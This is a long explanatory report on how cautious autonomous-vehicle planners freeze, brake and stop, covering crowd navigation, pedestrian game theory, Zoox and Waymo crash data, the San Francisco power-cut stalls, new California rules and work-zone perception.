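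Risk also adds up over the people in a single plan, just as it does over a trip. Ten pedestrians with an independent 1% risk each give a total risk of 9.6%. A planner with a 5% limit on the whole plan would accept a plan that passes five such pedestrians (4.9%) but not six (5.9%), even though it would pass any one of them alone.

Trautman and Krause argued that narrower forecasts would do little to solve the problem, because it has little to do with forecasts or their uncertainty. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's doctoral thesis (2013), gives the argument in full. Even if the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, each extra person's path takes up more of a fixed area of floor. The robot's best remaining path therefore gets worse as the crowd grows, until there is no free path. Uncertainty only blocks more of the floor. This can happen without a dense crowd, since a few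 people walking shoulder to shoulder can fill a corridor.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot planned its path as if no one would make room, so it took a wide detour and hit a wall.

The proof assumes that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, so its "perfect" forecast leaves out their reactions to the robot. A forecast that correctly included those reactions would show the gap that people were about to open.

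### How much better forecasts help on a street

Cars usually meet pedestrians at much lower densities than a robot in a canteen does. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing 4 m wide, and people arrive at random to cross its lane. Each person takes 2.5 seconds to walk across the lane. The car then needs half a second to react and 3 seconds to pull its 5 m length over the crossing at 2 m/s². It can go when at least *T* = 6 seconds separate one person from the next. If people arrive at a rate *λ*, the average wait for such a gap is:

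wait = (e^(*λT*) − *λT* − 1) / *λ*

With perfect forecasts of arrivals, the car can use every 6-second gap. With poor forecasts, it might insist on 8 seconds.

| People arriving | Average wait, 6 s gap | Average wait, 8 s gap |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 seconds | 6 s | 12 s |
| One every 2 seconds | 32 s | 99 s |
| One every second | 6.6 minutes | 50 minutes |

When one person arrives every two seconds, better forecasts cut the car's wait by two thirds, so Trautman and Krause overstate their case for a moderately busy street. They are right about a street where one person arrives every second, because even a car with perfect forecasts would wait more than six minutes unless somebody let it through.

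A robot can avoid some freezing without pedestrians' cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that identifies pedestrians who are likely to box it in and steers early to avoid the area where they would do so. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, beyond a certain density a robot can't fully avoid freezing unless people cooperate. A car also can't steer around people as freely as a small robot can.

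### Planning for other people's reactions

Trautman's remedy treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everybody together. Suppose a robot and a walker approach each other in a corridor. Taken alone, each keeps straight on 80% of the time and moves aside 20% of the time. Independent forecasts then give a 64% chance that both keep straight on and collide. The method multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that depends on the distance *d* between them:

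factor = 1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *h* sets the range of the effect, and *α* is just below 1. With *α* at 0.99, a combination of paths in which the robot and the walker meet keeps 1% of its weight, and one in which they pass at a distance of 3*h* keeps 99%. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the chance of a collision falls from 64% to about 2%. The two most likely outcomes, at about 44% each, are that only the robot moves aside and that only the walker does. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination.

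Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of his planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each diner separately was unsafe more than three times as often. This is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps in a crowd. But overhead cameras tracked the diners, and people may make room more calmly for a small robot than for a car.

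A car joining a busy lane faces a similar choice. Suppose traffic is moving at 8 m/s with 12 m between vehicles. The car is 5 m long and must keep one second's travel, or 8 m, clear in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 21 m. If its forecast ignores how its own plan affects other drivers, it predicts that they will all hold their speed and the gap will stay at 12 m, so the car stops at the end of the slip road.

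With a conditional forecast, the planner can predict what the driver behind the gap will do if the car signals and moves towards the line. Suppose 70% of drivers would slow by 2 m/s, which opens the missing 9 m in 4.5 seconds. The car can signal, watch for a second or two, and merge only if the other driver slows. If not, it drops back and tries again with the next driver. The chance that at least one of three drivers makes room is 1 − 0.3³ = 97%.

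Treating the 70% as a certainty is dangerous. A car that commits without watching will, three times in ten, enter a gap that leaves 3.5 m at each end. The driver behind covers that distance in under half a second, much less than the average reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Trautman warned that a model in which everyone gives way to the robot would make it "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. His joint model also expects cooperation, but he argues that the evidence overrides this expectation as someone comes closer without moving aside. This correction takes time, and a car moving at 8 m/s has less time to react than a robot in a canteen.

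### A comparison in simulated traffic

In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) tested how much conditional forecasts improve driving. Their planner picks five different four-second manoeuvres, such as an early lane change or staying in lane at a lower speed. A forecasting model that works with motion tokens, as MotionLM does, predicts how other road users will respond to each one. An optimiser then adjusts each manoeuvre against its own forecast, and the car follows the best result.

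The group replaced these forecasts with two simpler kinds and left the rest of the planner unchanged. It ran the tests in closed loop, with simulated road users that reacted to the car. All figures are out of 100.

| Forecast | Score, hard mixed scenes | Score, lane changes | Progress, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the car's plan | 85.4 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| Learned, ignores the car's plan | 85.5 | 84.7 | 74.2 |
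| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 | 78.3 |

In the mixed scenes, conditional forecasts made no difference. In lane changes they added 4.4 points, mostly because the car made more progress, which fits Trautman and Krause's diagnosis. But there were only 30 lane-change scenes, and none of the three versions caused a collision in them. The learned forecast that ignored the car's plan also did slightly worse in these scenes than assuming constant velocity, so a more sophisticated forecast didn't help the car merge when it left out how other drivers would react to the car.

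The optimiser is penalised for moving far from the original manoeuvre, because the forecast of other drivers' reactions applies only to manoeuvres close to it. In simulation, removing the penalty raised progress in the mixed scenes by 4.0 points, but compliance with the safe time-to-collision rule fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 in lane changes. The optimiser planned bolder manoeuvres using a forecast of how others would react to the gentler original, so its plans could wrongly depend on other drivers yielding.

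The planner is also slow. Even with all five manoeuvres processed in parallel, its stages take a total of about 236 milliseconds for each one, more than two of the car's 100-millisecond cycles.

### Pedestrians who play "chicken"

Pedestrians react to how a car behaves, and they may learn from it. In the game of chicken, two players head for the same spot and each would rather the other gave way. Suppose yielding delays a player by two seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 100 seconds. If the other player goes ahead 2% of the time, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.02 × 100 = 2 seconds, the same as from yielding, so a player gains nothing by changing strategy. When both players go ahead 2% of the time, they collide in 0.02² = 0.04% of encounters.

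If the car always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by going first and should do so every time. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argue that people learn this quickly, so a car that always yields can get stuck. They propose a version of the game of chicken played over many turns, in which both players become more likely to yield as they get closer, but the car always keeps a small chance of not yielding.

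They tested it on 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. Every half second, the vehicle chose between full and half speed according to the game. A passenger held down a switch that cut the motors when released.

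Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from near zero at 4 m to near certainty close to the vehicle, much as the game predicts. In the best fit, however, a collision was only as bad as a three-second delay.

Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save three seconds. The volunteers knew that the vehicle was moving very slowly and that someone could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that they may also have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass, which the model does not distinguish from a collision.

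The experiment doesn't establish that people learn to exploit a car that always yields, because it included no such car for comparison. The closest evidence is three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All three volunteers said they were testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the switch. Some people evidently do take advantage of a guaranteed stop, but three cases under these conditions are weak evidence of how common this would be on a street.

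A company could hardly use the threat of a collision in practice, because a taxi that met 100 pedestrians a day, with a 0.04% chance of a collision per encounter, would hit one about every 25 days. Soni and Fox's theory allows for a milder threat, such as coming close enough to make someone uncomfortable.

### What hard braking costs

A planner that avoids freezing may still brake when it should not. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles because their software could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles and were injured. Both vehicles were converted test vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Zoox had updated its software by 7 November 2024.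 NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation on 31 March 2025, lists four crashes in total.

The rule "when unsure, slow down" is at its worst when a car brakes because someone is approaching fast from behind. Suppose a motorcyclist is 15 m behind a car travelling at 13 m/s and is closing at 5 m/s. The rider has three seconds to slow down or steer around the car. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap closes in 1.4 seconds, which is less than the average reaction time.

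Other companies besides Zoox have faced similar problems. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled almost 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 after an investigation into hard braking.

### How often other drivers hit driverless cars from behind

If caution made driverless cars brake unpredictably, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the rates of two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

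| | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2% to 37%) |
| The vehicle behind hit it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35% to 103%) |

Waymo's cars almost never ran into anyone, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often than into human-driven cars. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

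Waymo's data set is larger but doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. Every such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit, so a car that never hit anyone but was hit as often as human drivers are would show a 50% reduction. If Waymo's cars run into others at 9% of the human rate, as in the IIHS study, then others run into them at roughly 95% of the human rate. This is a rough estimate because the two sources cover different years and count different crashes. Neither source shows that caution has caused others to hit Waymo's cars more often, but the evidence that others hit them less often is weak.

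Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. This is partly because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding other kinds of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where it would expect human drivers to have 404.

A cautious manoeuvre doesn't explain every crash in which someone else hits a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that cut off a Waymo, backed into it when it stopped, then pulled forward and backed into it again.

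### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

Over the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was injured. The company counts all such crashes, regardless of fault. Its crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the human rate comes from police records and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways.

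Waymo then adjusts the human rate by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and by allowing for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues instead filtered the automated-vehicle crashes to account for underreporting. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the ones that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22%. Their human rate covers the whole urban area without either of Waymo's adjustments.

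| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |

The overall reductions are similar, but the human rates behind them differ by a factor of 2.5, and by more than five in San Francisco. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with human drivers on the busy streets where it drives instead of across a wider urban area. A stricter check compares Waymo's own count, which includes minor injuries, with the lower IIHS human rate. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, so the adjustments affect the size of the reduction but not the finding that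 Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction in all crashes that people would report, with or without injury. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

Several limits apply to both comparisons:

- The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.
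- Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which left fewer people to injure. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it.
- The studies say little about deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but at the human rate it would have expected only about one, and there would have been none about a third of the time.
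- Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Crash rates also leave out the harm that caution does to other people, such as the time they lose behind a hesitant car or a stalled fleet. Other companies, including Zoox, don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate how often its cars crashed per mile before it fixed the braking fault.

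### Making the cars more assertive

The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Waymo made its cars drive more assertively during 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company needed the change to expand its service in San Francisco's busy traffic. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. This incident alone doesn't show that the new driving style caused the illegal turn.

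Waymo's crash rate has not risen since its cars began driving more assertively. An example on the company's safety page uses 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, a total Waymo reached in early 2025. That is 0.48 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.29 over all 271.3 million miles to June 2026. But Waymo also expanded into new areas and updated the rest of its software over that time, so the fall can't be credited to assertive driving. Airbag counts also leave out illegal turns and near misses, where the effects of bolder driving would probably show up first.

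## Stopping as a fallback

A frozen car stops because its planner finds no acceptable way forward. A driverless car may also have to stop when something breaks or when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, because nobody inside can take over. Engineers call the response to either event a fallback.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of automation, calls for a fallback when something the car needs for driving fails or when the car leaves its operational design domain, the set of places and conditions it was designed for. The goal is then a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Only Level 4 and 5 software must always be able to reach that stop without human help.

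The definition does not specify where the car should stop. J3016 allows the car to halt in its current path, move out of traffic or return to the depot, depending on the failure. *Minimal risk condition*, from Britain's standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt at once.

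Both are sensible, but a car that stops in the middle of a busy junction might also meet the definition. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, explains in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for years to add a "floor", or minimum standard, that a stop must meet to count.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the UN regulation on fully autonomous vehicles to 24 June 2026. The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition". According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a person to take over must reach this condition by itself if that person does not respond. In April, SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed wording to clarify that cars must aim to stop in a safe place that complies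 with traffic rules, whether or not they rely on such a person.

### Pausing, stopping, pulling over and asking

From the pavement, a driverless car standing in the road looks much the same whatever the reason. The software may be doing any of the following:

| | Typical trigger | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Someone is in the way, or no path looks safe enough | The driving software | The way clears and the car drives on |
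| Stop in lane | A fault that makes further driving unsafe | The driving software, or a simpler backup if that software has failed | Usually, staff come to the car |
| Pull-over | A fault that still allows some driving, a lost connection or a collision | The driving software | The car recovers, or staff collect it |
| Request for remote assistance | A scene the software can't interpret with enough confidence | The software asks, a person advises, and the software accepts or rejects the advice | An answer arrives, or the software resolves the question itself |

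A car can request remote assistance without stopping. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time. In one of its examples of remote assistance, a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

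Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's assistants answer questions from the cars and then return to a shared pool, rather than watching over particular cars. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

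Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its cars' questions to these staff range from whether a car is clean to which path it should take around an obstacle. Waymo says answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

Waymo also reports a much shorter median delay, 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, but this covers only sending the signal one way. A full answer still comes too late to prevent a collision at the kerb, and Waymo says remote assistance is not meant to prevent such collisions.

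The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote advice. The report also treats signal delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds as a serious risk, citing research on remote driving. This concern applies to Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. The delay matters much less when a car is stationary and waiting for advice.

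### The case for stopping when in doubt

An engineer who tells a car to stop whenever it is unsure relies on four premises:

1. A stopped car does little harm.
2. Other drivers can react to it in time.
3. The stopping manoeuvre is itself safe.
4. Someone will soon resolve the doubt.

All four usually hold for a single car on a city street. If the software can't predict what the pedestrian at the kerb will do, the car can stop short of her, wait a few seconds and drive on.

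### How much harm a stopped car does

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects.

At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters went to a working fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. Earlier, firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for the units behind them.

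Stopped Waymos also blocked seven of the city's transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because staff put their ordinary work ahead of paperwork, but warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

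The stopped cars were probably not in much danger, but harm fell on the people behind them. The planners described so far count only a car's own delay, comfort and risk of collision, so they score ten minutes stopped in front of an ambulance the same as ten minutes stopped in an empty side street.

San Francisco officials had already complained about unexpected stops, documenting dozens that impeded traffic in the months before Waymo won approval for commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

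### Whether other drivers can react

In city traffic, drivers behind a stopping car can mostly stop in time, since Waymo's cars do not appear in the crash data to be hit from behind more often than human-driven ones. Stopping on a freeway is riskier. The human driver in the first section, who needs 32.5 m to stop from 13 m/s, needs about 108 m from 29 m/s (65 mph). At night or round a bend, the driver may not recognise that a car ahead is stationary until there is less than that distance left.

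J3016's example for freeways is therefore a car that leaves the active lanes before it stops, which it can do only if it can still move. Waymo has built a tool for cars that stop one lane short of the shoulder. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

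### Whether the manoeuvre is safe

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

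Pulling over is normally a good response to a minor collision, because it clears the lane and protects the car from traffic behind. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. One of its cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent believed an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

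The mistake resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding a pedestrian's history. The Cruise car had no track of a person beneath it, so nothing led its planner to rate moving as dangerous. Pulling over is a short drive, and it relies on the same sensors and tracks that may just have failed. After a collision with a person, the safer default is to stay stopped until the car has positive evidence that the person is clear of it. A missing track is not enough, because the sensors cover the area under the car poorly.

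California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Deciding whether a car should stay put or move after a collision remains difficult. Waymo told Senator Markey that it designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote assistant has confirmed it. This avoids leaving a damaged car in traffic while the assistant responds, but it is safe only if the car can rule out a person underneath.

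A regulator that counts only failures to reach a stop could miss a case like Cruise's. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN rules, pointed out that the rules did not require a report when a car reached its minimal risk condition but came into conflict with someone on the way or stopped in an unsafe place.

### Whether someone will resolve the doubt

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still check with a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. The company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller power cuts.

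In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline for 20 December. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

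Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to about 64 times. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops. It had at first declined to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

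Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

### Why a threshold for one car fails for a fleet

Suppose 800 driverless cars serve a city. Each needs an assistant's advice about once an hour, for unrelated reasons, and each answer takes one minute. On average, 13 cars need an assistant at any moment. The number hardly ever passes 30, so a company with 30 assistants would almost never keep a car waiting.

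Then the power fails. Each car now meets a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at half of them. At first the cars send 80 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 30. The queue grows until enough cars have stopped that the rest send only 30 requests a minute. At that point 300 cars are driving, 30 are getting an answer and 470 are waiting. A car waits nearly 16 minutes for each request, plus the minute it takes to get the answer.

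Choosing the threshold by looking at one car is reasonable if no other cars are requesting help, since a minute's delay is worth accepting to avoid a mistake at a junction. But the harm from the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. Independent uncertainties average out over a large fleet, while a shared cause makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. The cars also run the same software, so they tend to be uncertain about the same things. Philip Koopman made a similar point to reporters after the power cut, saying that thousands of robotaxis that stop are a problem. He called the episode an "operational management failure".

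Judging by Waymo's published figures, the number of requests was probably not the whole explanation. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all those crossings had fallen between noon and 5:55 pm and each had prompted a request, there would have been about 20 requests a minute. Seventy assistants, the number on duty two months later, could have handled that if each request took a minute. So the requests may have bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or needed assistants with a particular certification.

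Smith suggested other possible causes, including a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home. When cars are stuck behind one another, answering a request from the car at the back doesn't help until the car in front moves, and a system that treats each car separately may answer them in the wrong order.

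Smith also thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 and not Level 4. J3016's example of the empty bag counts against this view, since it describes a Level 4 car that stops and waits for advice. But that wait is presumably short, and the standard sets no limit on how long or where a car can pause before it has failed to reach a minimal risk condition. A dark signal is not a fault in the car, and Waymo says its cars can handle one, so neither of the standard's triggers for a fallback clearly applied. The cars could therefore wait in the road without having to pull over.

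### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can step in sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

The second change reduces the car's uncertainty. When a car detects no lit lamp on a traffic light, either the light is out or the software has missed a lit lamp. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is out on a normal day, and the software misses one lit lamp in 10,000. The two explanations are then about equally likely, and asking a person makes sense. But if the car has data showing that 90% of the signals in the area are out, the chance that this one is out rises above 99.99%. The car can then act without asking and without accepting more risk.

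This works for a cause that Waymo has anticipated and someone has marked on the map. An earthquake or a wildfire would create other kinds of uncertainty. The remote connection could also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That is a good fallback for one car, but if a whole city's network fails, hundreds of cars will look for kerb space at the same time, possibly on streets that people are using to evacuate.

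A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer, as one did before a Waymo passed a stopped school bus, so a fast answer may still be wrong.

### What regulators now require

Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet and are tested in exercises with city agencies. It also asked for public data on where cars stop and for how long.

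California's DMV adopted some stricter rules in April 2026, though it is phasing some of them in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message.
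- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and remote staff must meet standards for training and licensing.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, its area, its speed or the weather it drives in.

The 30-second limit would have ended the long waits on the hotline, but it applies to calls from first responders, not to the cars' own requests for advice. The two-minute rule works only if the cars can move. A car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal, with another robotaxi in front of it, could receive the order and still be there two minutes later. The power to limit fleet size comes closest to addressing the cause of the December failure, since a queue depends on the number of cars and how each one behaves.

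When Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let it expand in northern and southern California, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May to describe how it protects riders during major disruptions. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August and ruled that San Diego's objection was outside the scope of that decision, because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads and broader policy belongs in a separate rulemaking.

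## Construction zones

In a construction zone, the software may not detect anything out of the ordinary, and the car then drives at full speed into a lane where people are working. The Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic signals in San Francisco, by contrast, had detected that something was unusual.

### Why work zones are hard

A stored map gives a self-driving car the lane layout and speed limit, but road crews can change both overnight. A lane that is open on the map may end at a row of cones, traffic may run along the shoulder or on the wrong side of the centre line, and the old painted lines may lead into a trench.

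Software can also fail to recognise a row of cones as a barrier. Federal guidance in the United States allows the cones beside a closed lane to be spaced, in feet, up to twice the speed limit in mph, which is 130 feet (40 m) at 65 mph. Software that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle would treat the gaps as drivable. It has to recognise the row as one line and work out which side is open, but it also has to recognise that a single cone that has fallen off a truck doesn't mark a closed lane.

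Signs and workers in construction zones override the usual traffic rules. A flagger, the worker who directs traffic by hand, can hold cars at a green light or wave them across a solid line. The software has to follow the flagger's directions, but not those of every pedestrian who waves.

Workers also move differently from the pedestrians in most training data, who wait at kerbs and cross roads. A worker may stand in a lane for ten minutes with her back to traffic and then step out from behind a truck without looking, because the cones are supposed to keep cars away.

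In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released ROADWork, a public dataset of work zones, because general driving datasets contain few of them. Existing general-purpose vision models did badly on it. Training on the dataset raised average precision, a detection score out of 100, by 26.2 points for work-zone objects and 23.9 points for signs. The researchers also used videos of cars driving through work zones to train a model to predict the way through. It predicted the direction of the next goal within half a degree in 53.6% of cases, and that of the path in 75.3%.

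Half a degree is a strict tolerance. It allows a sideways error of 0.35 m at 40 m and 0.9 m at 100 m, while a 2 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. Many of the misses may therefore be harmless, but a few may put the path on the wrong side of the cones. A score that counts only the hits doesn't distinguish these from the harmless misses.

### An empty lane looks safe

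In a work zone, a self-driving car is uncertain about where the road is. The forecasts in earlier sections do not capture this because they represent only uncertainty about where other road users will be.

Suppose a car is driving at 29 m/s (65 mph) in heavy traffic, and the lane to its right is closed and empty for the next 200 m. The predicted collision probability in the closed lane is close to zero because there are no road users there to forecast. The closed lane would appear safer than the open one under a chance constraint, a CVaR limit or a reachable set. A planner that considered only other road users would therefore favor moving over and speeding up.

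The software therefore needs a separate estimate of whether each piece of ground is open to traffic. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, built a camera-only, end-to-end system that makes a related estimate and uses it in planning:

1. A network draws the scene from above. For every small patch of ground, it gives each class of surface a score and a typical error for that score.
2. The software adds random errors of that size to the scores many times, converts each result into probabilities and averages them.
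3. It adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get *p*, the chance that a car can drive on the patch.
4. It measures how undecided that is, from 0 to 1: *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).
5. It gives the patch a safety score: *S* = *p*(1 − *H*) + 0.5*H*.
6. The planner proposes several paths. It discards any that cross non-drivable ground, and it favours those whose worst patch has a high score.

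The averaging in the second step keeps the network from being overconfident. Suppose "drivable" leads "not drivable" by 4 points on the network's internal scale. Ignoring any error in that lead, the probability *p* that the patch is drivable is 98%. If the lead has a typical error of 4 points, averaging lowers *p* to about 82% and the safety score from 0.92 to 0.60. The score is exactly 0.5 when *p* = 50%.

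A path's score depends only on its worst patch, so one doubtful patch lowers the score of the whole path. All the candidate paths cover the same few seconds, so a slower path is shorter and may end before the doubtful patch. If the planner proposes such a path, the car can slow down for an unclear road without a separate rule about speed.

Ryu and colleagues report the best results to date on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, including its hard and safety-critical subsets. The other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so it tests how a system chooses a path over a few seconds rather than a whole drive through a work zone.

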